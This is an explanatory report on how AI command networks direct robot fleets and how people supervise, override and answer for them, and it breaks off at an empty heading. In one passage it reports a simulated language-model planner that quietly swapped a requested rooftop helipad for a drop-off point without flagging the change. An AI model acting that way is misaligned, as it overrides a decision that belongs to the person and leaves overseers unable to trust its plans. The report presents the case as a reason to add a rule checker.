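# Robots commanded by AI networks: human control, override and accountability

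## What does it mean for an AI network to command robots?

A command network is software, linked to many robots, that decides which robot does what, when and where. Companies run warehouse carts and driverless taxis with such software, armed forces are developing it for groups of drones, and researchers have begun to give part of the planning to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People stay involved, but their work changes from operating robots to supervising them. An operator directs one robot's actions as they happen, for example by steering a cart with a joystick and camera. Steering from a distance in this way, movement by movement, is called teleoperation. A supervisor sets goals for robots, watches them and intervenes when needed. For example, a supervisor might tell a program to clear the inbound dock by six o'clock, and the program then divides the work among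 two hundred carts, picks their routes and decides which cart waits at each junction.

In the second case, there are too many carts for people to steer each one with a joystick. If each of two hundred carts needs a new task every four minutes, the system has to make fifty assignments a minute, in addition to planning routes. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) concluded in *Swarm Robotics* (2020) that direct control of each unit in a military swarm would be counterproductive and most likely impossible.

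In what engineers call supervisory control, a robot carries out whole tasks by itself while a person instructs it, watches, and can take back control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes this from direct control, where a person intervenes constantly, and shared control, where person and machine each run some functions (the crew of an armed drone handles targeting while the aircraft does much of its own flying). Supervisory control is common in space and in the deep sea, where signals take too long for a person to steer the robot. The robot senses and corrects its own movements on board, so a slow link only slows the arrival of new tasks. However, the supervisor has to judge in advance when intervention will be necessary. The ICRC points out that this requires a predictable environment, and a warehouse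 with marked aisles is closer to that than a city street.

### From a goal to a moving wheel

An order passes through several layers between the supervisor and the motors, and what a person can see and change differs at each. The first layer is the goal, which the supervisor wrote and so can see in full and replace. But a goal leaves a lot undecided. For example, "Clear the dock by six" does not determine whether a late pallet of medicine goes ahead of an early pallet of shoes.

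The planner, which may be an optimisation program or a language model, decides which robot does what. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an ordered list, matching each phase of the job to a robot and one of its skills. A person can read such a list and reject it or ask for another, if the design allows time for this. In a busy fleet, the list soon changes. The planner in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) reassigns tasks in response to events, so a supervisor of such a system who approves one plan may be watching a different one five minutes later.

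Liu and colleagues put a checker, an ordinary deterministic program, between the planner and the robots. The planner can only propose steps, which the checker releases one at a time. Before releasing a step, the checker verifies that the robot has the required skill and is in a fit state, that the details are valid and match what the person asked for, that the step comes next in the permitted order, and that any information it depends on has arrived. They tested this in twenty simulated scenarios in which a drone looked for a casualty and a wheeled rover then drove to the spot. Eight scenarios had planted faults, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position. With the rules written into the planner's instructions but no checker, 23 per cent of the steps sent to the robots were faulty. All eight planted faults got through, and six of them set a robot moving. With the same instructions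 and the checker switched on, none got through. The sample is small (the confidence interval around that zero reaches 8 per cent), and the checker catches only violations of rules that engineers have written down, so it cannot help if a permitted grasp fails. It still helps the supervisor considerably, because people can inspect and edit the rules beforehand and the supervisor receives a report when a step is refused.

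The robot's onboard controller next turns "go to bay 14" into a path and then into wheel speeds. A supervisor may see the robot's position, its speed and perhaps a camera picture. The controller makes corrections many times a second, and nobody approves them individually. A person can send a new destination, order a halt or, where the robot allows it, take over by teleoperation.

The last layer consists of onboard safety functions, such as a laser scanner that cuts motor power when something comes too close. These should work without any network. An engineer sets the trigger distances at installation, and a supervisor usually sees only a stationary robot and a fault code. The aim is a safe state, such as parked and powered down, in which the robot endangers no one. Stopping does not always achieve this, as in the ICRC's example of a self-driving car that halts abruptly on a fast, busy road.

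An override is a human instruction that replaces or cancels what the machine was going to do. It can enter at any of these layers, and the layer determines how many robots it affects. A new goal redirects the whole fleet, but only after the planner has processed it. The red button on a cart stops that cart at once, but the other 199 keep driving towards it.

### Three arrangements and how they break

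Designers can put the decisions in one place or spread them out. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-analysis publication, lists four models for drone swarms: a central planner that assigns tasks to every unit, a hierarchy with squad leaders, agreement by voting or auction, and coordination that emerges as each unit reacts to its neighbours. Centralization is a matter of degree, and *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) places a system on the scale by who communicates with whom, how the robots coordinate, and how much they use information about the whole task. Three arrangements are enough for questions of human control: central command, central command with a fallback on board each robot, and a distributed swarm without a central node.

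They differ most when something breaks. Link loss is a break in communication between a robot and its command network. Correlated failure occurs when one cause makes many robots fail or ask for help at once. A fleet that handles single faults well can still handle shared ones badly. In the 96-robot fleet of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robot 20 lost contact with a motion sensor at 11:24 and was back at work by 11:37, while the others carried on. On the evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, by contrast, more than a hundred driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time, leaving some passengers stuck for up to ninety minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a short article on a website of curiosities, relays this account from the city's traffic police. It gives no established cause, but the timing suggests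 a shared one.

Spare robots do not cure this. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study that relies on repair robots, gives the approximation

$$A_{\text{fleet}} \approx (1 - q_c)\,A_{k|n}$$

where $A_{k|n}$ is the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ robots are working when each fails independently, and $q_c$ is the probability of a fault that disables them together. With the study's figures, $A_{k|n} = 0.9995$ and $q_c = 0.001$, availability falls to about 0.9985. Over a year that turns roughly four hours without enough robots into thirteen. More robots push $A_{k|n}$ towards 1, but the fleet can never do better than $1 - q_c$.

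Under central command, one program issues every task and the robots do little without it. This makes planning efficient because all the information is in one place. *Contribution à l'Optimisation d'un Comportement Collectif pour un Groupe de Robots Autonomes* (2023) observes that the central node is also the weakest point, since the system stops working if the node fails or the connection to it breaks. A robot that loses its connection can at best finish its last instruction and stand still. The usual remedy is a duplicate node, which protects against a server failure but not against a faulty update that runs on both nodes and so affects every robot.

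The second arrangement keeps the central planner but equips each robot to operate alone for a while. If a robot loses its link, it can complete its trip or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping by itself when it cannot carry on. This works well for one lost robot, but many robots can still fail together if they depend on the same thing, which may be a group of people. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Fortune (2025) reported driverless Waymo taxis stationary at dead traffic lights, some in the middle of the crossing. The company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), describes gridlock across the city. The cars could handle dark signals, and Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, reproduces a passage in which Waymo says they crossed more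 than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation first through remote assistance, in which a person answers a robot's question or suggests a course while the robot keeps driving itself. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars had to wait. Stanford CIS adds that some taxis were blocking other taxis, a jam that is hard to clear when staff and software treat each car as a separate case.

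In a distributed swarm, each robot acts on what it senses and what its neighbours transmit, without a central node. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists the absence of a single point of failure among the main advantages of this approach. A robot out of radio contact keeps following its local rules. The same design has a drawback for the supervisor, because there is no central node through which to stop the whole swarm. A stop order has to reach every robot or spread from one to the next.

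Robots without a central controller can still fail together. In simulations of robots collecting resources, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found swarms robust to individual faults except where too few working robots remained or where some depended on a failed one. A robot stuck in a corridor blocked those behind it, and robots that relied on a chain of neighbours to keep contact with a fixed point could end up stranded. Robots can also fail together because they share an error. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents that vote, cites older experiments in which independently written programs failed on the same difficult inputs. It argues that variety among the voters does not help when they all use the same faulty evidence. Applying this to robots is an inference, but a direct one. Fifty drones with the same software version and the same false satellite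 position will make the same mistake without any of them giving an order.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe human involvement. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch and veto. A person out of the loop can do neither once the machine has started. These terms imply a single loop, but the ICRC notes that there may be several, such as a low one for specific functions and a high one for general goals.

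A person can be in, on and out of the loop during a single trip by a delivery robot. The planner proposes a route and a time, and the robot does not move until a supervisor accepts, so the person is in the loop for the plan. Once the robot is under way, the supervisor is on the loop, able to follow its position on a map and cancel the trip. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the robot brakes before any picture of the child has reached a screen. The person is out of the loop for that movement and for every other turn of the wheels. When the robot later meets a closed pavement, it sends the supervisor two detours to choose from, and the person is back in the loop for that one choice. A company that advertises a human in the loop because of the first approval accurately describes the plan but not the driving.

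In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson from horse and rider: two parties can share control or pass it back and forth, and control can sit at different layers. It is therefore more informative to ask which decision a person can affect and how quickly.

The on-the-loop label needs particular care because it depends on conditions that can lapse. According to the ICRC, this kind of supervision is effective only if the person has continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of acting, such as a communication link. A robot rolling at 1.5 metres a second covers six metres in the four seconds a supervisor might take to notice a problem and press a key. If the link drops, the supervisor is out of the loop, even if still formally assigned to supervise the robot.

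### Authority, control and accountability

Authority concerns who may give orders, control concerns whose orders take effect, and accountability concerns who must answer for the result. Military usage blurs the first two. In the definitions that UNIDIR collects, command is the authority to decide what forces should do, and control is the authority to oversee how they do it. The distinction between authority and control matters more for machines, because software can do something other than what it was ordered to do.

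Liu and colleagues found a small example of this in a second test, with a humanoid and a four-legged robot behind simulated interfaces. A person asked the system to carry a red cube to the rooftop helipad, which was not on its list of places. A planner that had the full rules but no checker wrote an instruction to go to the drop-off point instead, without flagging the change. The planner thus controlled a choice that the person had the authority to make. The checker prevented this by refusing any destination that the person had not requested.

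When an AI network commands robots, control over individual tasks and routes moves from operators and dispatchers to the software. Control over how the software chooses moves to the engineers and managers who wrote its objective, rules and fallback behaviour, perhaps months earlier and in another building. Authority need not move with control. The supervisor may keep the right to stop any of the two hundred carts, and the software has only the permissions that people have given it. Accountability does not pass to the software either. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on design requirements for AI systems, treats responsibility as a quality that only humans have.

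The trouble is that the three can drift apart. The same paper adopts a rule of proportion for any person in such a system, which one can write as

$$\text{ability} \geq \text{authority} \geq \text{responsibility}$$

A person should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The supervisor who has the right to stop two hundred carts but can follow only a handful has authority over carts they cannot control, contrary to this rule. A firm that blames that supervisor for a collision on the far side of the building holds them responsible based on authority they could not use.

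One reply to this worry comes from the wider debate about how much influence a person needs, which is also called *meaningful human control*. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that a commander can remain responsible without constant direct control, through directives written before the machines set out. Armies have long commanded human subordinates this way. The argument then depends on whether the directives constrain what the software does. Liu and colleagues' planner had written rules, but without a program to enforce them, about a quarter of the steps it issued were still faulty. A commander who relied on written rules alone would be answerable for movements that the rules had forbidden.

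## How do today's robot command networks work, and what do they decide?

Command networks differ in how much they leave for people and robots to decide. In a warehouse, software may choose every turn a cart takes. In a driverless taxi service, the passenger chooses the destination, the car drives itself, and remote staff help when the car sends a request.

### A shelf crosses a warehouse

Suppose a customer buys a phone charger from Amazon. The charger sits on a movable shelf, called a pod, on a large storage floor. A robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where someone picks out the charger. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes such a floor as a network of marked locations joined by permitted moves. A central coordinator issues tasks. At each step, a robot can drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait.

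The customer and the worker at the station each make one choice, and software makes most of the choices in between. Traffic is the difficult part, because hundreds of robots get in each other's way and a jam in one aisle can spread across the floor. Amazon Robotics therefore trained several foundation models (large neural networks that engineers can later adapt to particular jobs) to forecast how a fleet will move. The models use a recent history of the floor, such as the robots' positions, headings, goals and loads, to predict the robots' next states, next actions, or both.

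The team tested four designs on a week of data from seven warehouse floors, which it had kept out of the training set. Each model had to predict sixty seconds of movement. The design that did best on most measures follows each robot together with its thirty nearest neighbours, and does not take in the whole floor. Its predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, after an adjustment for timing. The team also compared predicted and actual congestion, measured as

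$$\frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

where $t_{\text{free}}$ is the travel time if robots could pass through one another. Here the same model had a relative error of 3.4 per cent. If robots really lost 20 per cent of their time to congestion, an error of that size would put the forecast between about 19.3 and 20.7 per cent. A much larger model that treated the floor as an image had an error of 187 per cent. The models differed in size and training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of the design. Still, a model that misplaces a single robot by several metres can apparently be quite good at estimating how crowded the floor will be, which is what a coordinator needs for planning.

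The models in the paper forecast traffic, which is different from commanding it. The paper presents congestion forecasts, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications that the models should support, and the researchers hope eventually to use the models beyond simulation. Amazon's public claims are bolder. In July 2025 Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, quoted Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, comparing DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a congested city. In its own announcement, Amazon claimed that DeepFleet would coordinate robots across its network and improve their travel time by 10 per cent, but gave no baseline or method for the figure. The paper's error measurements cannot confirm it because they show only how well the models predict.

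Amazon also announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, whereas the paper puts the number at "hundreds of thousands". Both figures could be right if the million includes robots that Amazon has since retired. Many people still work in the buildings. Amazon reports that advanced robotics at its fulfilment centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, which it launched in late 2024, requires 30 per cent more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. These employees keep the robots running but do not decide which pod comes next.

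### The messages between fleet control and cart

Amazon makes its own robots and can design them to suit its software, but a factory that buys carts from several manufacturers needs a common format for orders. The VDA, the German car industry association, publishes one with the VDMA, which represents mechanical engineering firms. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually known as VDA 5050, defines the messages that pass between robots and a command network, which it calls fleet control.

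People make their main choices before the carts start work. The company running the site defines the routes, places the loading stations and chargers, and enters each cart's size and load capacity. Fleet control then assigns orders, calculates routes for carts that follow fixed lines, resolves deadlocks, and may interrupt a transport job to send a cart to charge. The cart has to track its position, follow its route, carry out actions such as lifting, and keep reporting its status.

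An order lists points and the stretches between them. Fleet control marks each point and stretch as released or not yet released. The cart may drive only the released part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, is a preview. In the standard's example, an order runs through points f, d, g, b and h, with only the first three released. If no update arrives, the cart must stop at g. Normally fleet control sends one before the cart gets there, which releases b and h and adds another point, i, to the horizon.

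Fleet control may change the horizon freely, so it can still send the cart somewhere else after g. It may not change the base. Wireless messages can arrive late or not at all, and fleet control must therefore assume that the cart has already driven everything it released. A cart that loses its connection also continues to the last released point. If that point is a distance $d$ away and the cart moves at speed $v$, the cart keeps going for roughly

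$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second with thirty metres of its route released can drive for twenty seconds while fleet control cannot reach it. Releasing shorter stretches reduces this time, but carts then halt whenever an update is slightly late. VDA 5050 leaves traffic management to the makers of fleet control, so the supervisor works with the balance the engineers chose.

Only fleet control can cancel an order, which it does by sending the cart a message. The cart should then stop as soon as possible, although one that follows fixed lines may have to continue to the next suitable point, and some actions must be finished first. The VDA describes cancellation as unreliable because the message travels over a wireless network. Someone standing next to the cart may have a pause button, but pressing it leaves the order in place.

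A cart can also refuse an order, for example because it cannot lift the load high enough, has no map of the area, or cannot find a route to the destination. If a pallet blocks part of the cart's lane and the order requires permission to leave the line, the cart sends a request to fleet control, which can grant, queue or reject it, and can later revoke the permission. If no answer comes in time, the cart must treat the request as rejected. A program answers these requests without a person's involvement.

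Version 3.0, released in March 2026, covers carts with different degrees of autonomy, and VDA said at the release that projects can choose a control structure to match. A freely navigating robot, for example, can plan its own path and report it to fleet control. The standard is voluntary and covers only communication. It sets no safety requirements and does not divide responsibilities among the site's owner, the integrator, the robot maker and the supplier of fleet control. Two warehouses could both follow it and still give their staff very different powers.

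### A taxi asks for advice

Driverless taxis depend less on central software to move, because each car carries its own driving system. The work left to people is harder to see from outside. On 3 February 2026, according to his office, US Senator Edward Markey sent fourteen questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained how Aurora's driverless trucks use remote assistance. A specialist gives the truck information or advice, which it follows only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

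Waymo's reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes a similar arrangement in more detail. Suppose a car finds the street half blocked by a removal van. The car sends a request, and software matches it with an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant looks at the scene and suggests a path around the van. The car checks the path against what its sensors detect and may reject it. McNamara cites a case in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. After advising the car, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

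In this part of the operation, the software assigns work to people. It decides which assistant sees which car, and it reassigns an assistant's tasks if they log out for a break. The assistant does not set the taxi's destination or watch its journey. McNamara states that assistants do not monitor cars to spot when they should intervene. They are therefore advisers, and supervisors only in a loose sense.

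Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The number of trips is a better measure of their workload than the number of cars, since not every car is on the road and most do not need help at a given moment. Each week, Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips, and 70 people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work. Even if they spent every minute answering cars, they could give the average trip less than two minutes, so the arrangement works only if most trips need little or no human attention.

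Communication delays also explain why the car keeps control. According to McNamara, the median time for a signal to travel one way is about 150 milliseconds between a car and the American centres and about 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a public account of the same work, compares this to the blink of an eye. Markey had also asked for the worst case, which a median doesn't show. The assistant also has to look at the scene and enter an answer, so a complete exchange takes seconds on average. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but nearly 70 metres in five seconds. An assistant could not avoid a collision by giving advice at that pace, and Waymo does not expect assistants to do so.

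McNamara also reports that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed. On that account, the car does not need approval to act, so the assistant is not strictly in the loop. But during the San Francisco blackout, some cars did wait when answers were slow, and advice can work as permission in practice if a car stays put until it arrives.

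Waymo's rule against remote driving has one partial exception. A member of its Event Response Team, a group of senior staff in the United States, could prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road and onto the shoulder. This is close to teleoperation, although McNamara says staff have never used the tool outside training.

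Other companies give their staff different roles. Staff at May Mobility can approve a car's proposed actions when these go beyond its pre-approved driving behaviour, which brings a person nearer to being in the loop. Zoox monitors its robotaxis as well as answering their requests. It also tracks how busy its staff are, and may take taxis out of service if the staff have too much to do. Tying the number of taxis on the road to the number of people available to help seems a sensible precaution against many cars needing help at once.

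The companies' accounts leave out figures that an outsider would need to check them. Waymo withheld the frequency of requests and its ratio of assistants to cars as confidential business information, and Aurora, when asked about frequency, said that it varies. Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and called for a federal investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). McNamara cites a 2025 independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which visited one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the work followed industry guidance on remote assistance. The audit supports his description of what assistants do, but it gives the public no figures for how often they do it or how often their advice changes a car's plan.

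### A plain-language order to a mixed fleet

The US military wants to put many more vehicles under each person's command. According to Breaking Defense (2026), an uncrewed military vehicle typically needs at least one trained operator to control it remotely for all but the most basic tasks. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would turn an instruction in everyday English into detailed commands for a group of vehicles. A service member without special training could then give the order by text or voice.

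The Defense Innovation Unit runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and offers up to $100 million in awards (DIU, 2026). Competitors work through increasingly difficult rounds, and those who fail a round drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus.

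An order of this kind might be to watch the harbour mouth until dawn, stay five kilometres offshore, and keep enough fuel to return. The person giving it has chosen what to watch, for how long and within what limits. The software would still have to choose the boats, place them, and decide when one should relieve another. The order might also leave a conflict unsettled, for instance if a boat can keep enough fuel only by leaving its post an hour early. The software could then ask a person or decide for itself, and a supervisor would need to know which it does.

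Donovan appears to recognise this, since he insisted that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". DIU's announcement does not specify how the software should achieve that, or how a person could stop a vehicle after giving the order. Maintaining that understanding would be difficult in a large fleet, because a display that reported every decision would overwhelm the person the software is supposed to help, while a summary could leave out an important decision.

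By autumn 2026 the project had moved on to live tests. ExecutiveGov, a publication on government contracting, reported that evaluators were considering whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could bring together different types of vehicle. (The Pentagon uses the word "operator", although setting goals for a whole fleet is a supervisor's job.) The department plans to publish the results only when the competition ends. Workload alone would be an ambiguous measure of success, because it falls both when the software plans well and when people stop checking its plans. The results will be more useful if they include how often the vehicles did what the person had meant.

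In company footage described by NextGen Defense, a single human order to Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator software led to an attack involving several machines. After the system confirmed the order, ground vehicles moved into hiding places and launched drones, which searched for a target and shared their sensor data. One drone then attacked while another kept watch and produced a report. Scout AI selected the footage and chose the conditions, so the footage shows only that the sequence is possible under those conditions. It does not include a failure rate or make clear what the human supervisor did between the order and the attack. Military rules on the use of force are directly relevant to that period.

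The Pentagon is also planning an organisation to bring such systems into use. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, with a target start date of 1 October 2027. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will prepare for it and test a way of buying equipment that links troops more closely with manufacturers. The command would be an organisation of people, separate from the software that directs drones.

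The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* calls it "a concept" and reports that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. Meanwhile, ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels in 2026. Those figures do not show how many of these machines any shared software can command.

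### When a language model writes the plan

The Orchestrator would take orders in ordinary language, unlike DeepFleet, which learned from robots' movements and does not interpret instructions. Large language models are attractive for interpreting such orders because they can turn a sentence into a list of tasks for different machines. But they can also change its meaning, as the unchecked planner in Liu and colleagues' test did when it replaced the rooftop helipad with the drop-off point.

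A warehouse could combine the two approaches, with a language model choosing the tasks and fleet control sending them out as VDA 5050 orders. Under the standard, a cart would reject a lift beyond its reach or a destination on a map it does not have. But it would have no reason to reject a feasible order that was wrong, such as a valid route to the drop-off point when somebody wanted the helipad. A program like Liu and colleagues' checker, or a person with time to read the plan, would have to compare the order with the original request.

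How much the software's decisions matter depends on what the robots can do. When security robots patrol a car park at night and only observe, software may plan their rounds and choose which camera image to send to a guard, but the guard decides whether to walk over, speak to someone or call the police. A poor plan can still leave a corner unwatched or waste the guard's time on a false alarm. But the robots do not detain anyone, and the guard, who makes the most serious decision, still has a chance to catch a mistake before acting. If the same software directed armed drones, there would be much less room to correct a mistake.

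The table shows how the work is divided in each case. The entries for the Orchestrator describe the Pentagon's plans, and those for the language-model team describe a simulation.

| System | Who sets the goal | What assigns tasks | What moves the machine | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse carts using VDA 5050 | The company running the site, through its transport jobs | Fleet control | The cart, along released stretches | Fleet control, by an unreliable cancel message; a worker, where the cart has a pause button; the cart itself, at the last released point |
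| Waymo taxi | The passenger | Dispatch software for trips; a matching system for requests to assistants | The car's own driving system | The car, by pulling over; remote assistants give advice |
| Military fleet under the Orchestrator | A member of the armed forces, in plain language | The Orchestrator | Each vehicle's own controls | Not specified in DIU's announcement |
| Drone and rover team tested by Liu and colleagues | A person, in plain language | A language model, subject to a checker | Each robot's own controller | The checker, by refusing the next step |
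| Security robots that only observe | The site's security staff | Patrol software | The robot | Security staff, if the design gives them a stop command |

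## How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. Published figures range from one to more than a hundred, mainly because robots differ in how often they need a person and for how long. Companies have a commercial interest in a high number. For example, the computer scientist Julie Adams argues in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that drone delivery at scale will require one person to be responsible for many drones.

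### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a robot that someone has stopped watching. It makes good progress for a while, then drifts off course or meets an obstacle. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. One robot therefore takes up the fraction $IT/(IT+NT)$ of a person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

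$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot works for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 31 robots. The supervisor gives each robot a minute in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. A teleoperated robot needs help almost all the time, so one person can supervise only about one.

An engineer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but neither is as simple as the formula suggests. Slowing a robot down lengthens neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, but it gets no more work done. A more capable robot may run for hours but need instructions that take just as long to write. People who distrust a robot also step in before they need to.

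Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction takes longer as the fleet grows. The supervisor has to pick a robot, work out its situation, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands, and the first two steps get harder with more robots. If each extra robot added three seconds to every interaction, each interaction in a fleet of 17 would take 1.8 minutes instead of one, and the formula would give a fan-out of between 17 and 18, down from 31.

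### Time spent waiting for a person

The formula also assumes that a person helps as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting ($WT$):

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. If the robot in the earlier example waits a minute and a half for the supervisor to notice it and half a minute for the supervisor to be free, the calculation becomes $30/(1+2)+1$, and fan-out drops from 31 to 11.

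In an experiment to measure real waits, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, while the person changed their routes when threats appeared and made sure each drone attacked the right target in time. Three people used each of four versions of the software, and everyone completed an easier and a harder half-hour session. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the person worked out and sent an answer. Waits that began because the person hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds.

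When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, their estimates of capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The estimate fell least for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The person supervising this version was on the loop and had little routine work, but still missed problems. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes to ease them. In the harder session, people using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help at that moment, and long queues formed.

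With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. The number of drones also stayed at four, so Cummings and Mitchell calculated capacity from measured times and did not test it by adding drones. They describe the result as an upper limit. Their finding about unnoticed problems matters most for robots that cannot detect when they need help. A taxi that requests help avoids much of the delay before a person notices the problem, but its request can still wait in a queue.

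### One commander and a hundred robots

A much higher number comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training site built like a town, and answers its title question "Yes!" Small drones and wheeled robots searched the site for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. The swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, though not all moved at once.

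The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. If the commander ordered a survey of a building, for example, software chose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. A plan written before the mission could launch dozens of vehicles at a time, and the commander once prepared a single order meant for nearly sixty.

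Fan-out is higher when an operator can give one order to a group of robots. If an order takes one minute to give and sets twenty robots to work, the operator spends three seconds on each robot. With 30 minutes of neglect time, the original formula then gives a fan-out of 601. The number is this high only as long as the robots can share an order and none of them needs individual attention.

To see how hard the commanders were working, Adams and colleagues recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds, and anything at or above 60 on a scale of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, showed overload. Overload was more common in some periods. On the day official visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible,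 and 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload.

Dealing with a broken system was harder for the commander than supervising a large swarm that worked. On the following day, the radio network kept failing, and the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander tried to issue orders while the faults continued and was overloaded for four minutes and fifteen seconds, the longest such period in the exercise. Half an hour later, the same commander was supervising more than a hundred simulated vehicles, and their estimated workload stayed mostly within the normal range.

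One commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate vehicles. It could mix real and simulated drones in the same order, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so he had to select only simulated ones by hand. Because of this fault, he had to make many separate choices for a task he could otherwise have assigned to a group.

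The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. The headset prevented the researchers from measuring visual workload, so they used an average from an earlier model, even though watching was a large part of the job. The data also show how strained the commanders were, but not how often they would have noticed a robot doing something wrong.

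The person commanding the swarm relied on others to change batteries, watch for danger and keep the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper from the same programme, divides the human team into five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. A ratio of a hundred robots to one commander therefore leaves out most of the people who kept the robots working.

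In simulations that DARPA and the US Army ran under a programme called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), soldiers also slowed the robots down when they intervened. The delay may be worthwhile if the soldier prevents a serious mistake. If the robots were already doing well, the soldier has only used up attention that another robot might have needed.

A newer experiment suggests that a supervisor's workload also depends on what they were watching a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewers named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen viewers saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips, and the other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 with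 larger changes.

Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy. But after a slight decrease, people tended to report a workload as high as that of viewers whose swarm had been that size all along, or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. After a slight increase, they reported the same workload or less. With jumps of eight drones or more, these differences in workload faded, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a large change makes people start afresh. The samples were small and people only had to watch, so the results are weak evidence of how people would give orders or solve problems. They are still evidence against setting a single safe number of robots for a whole shift.

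### Why the average misleads

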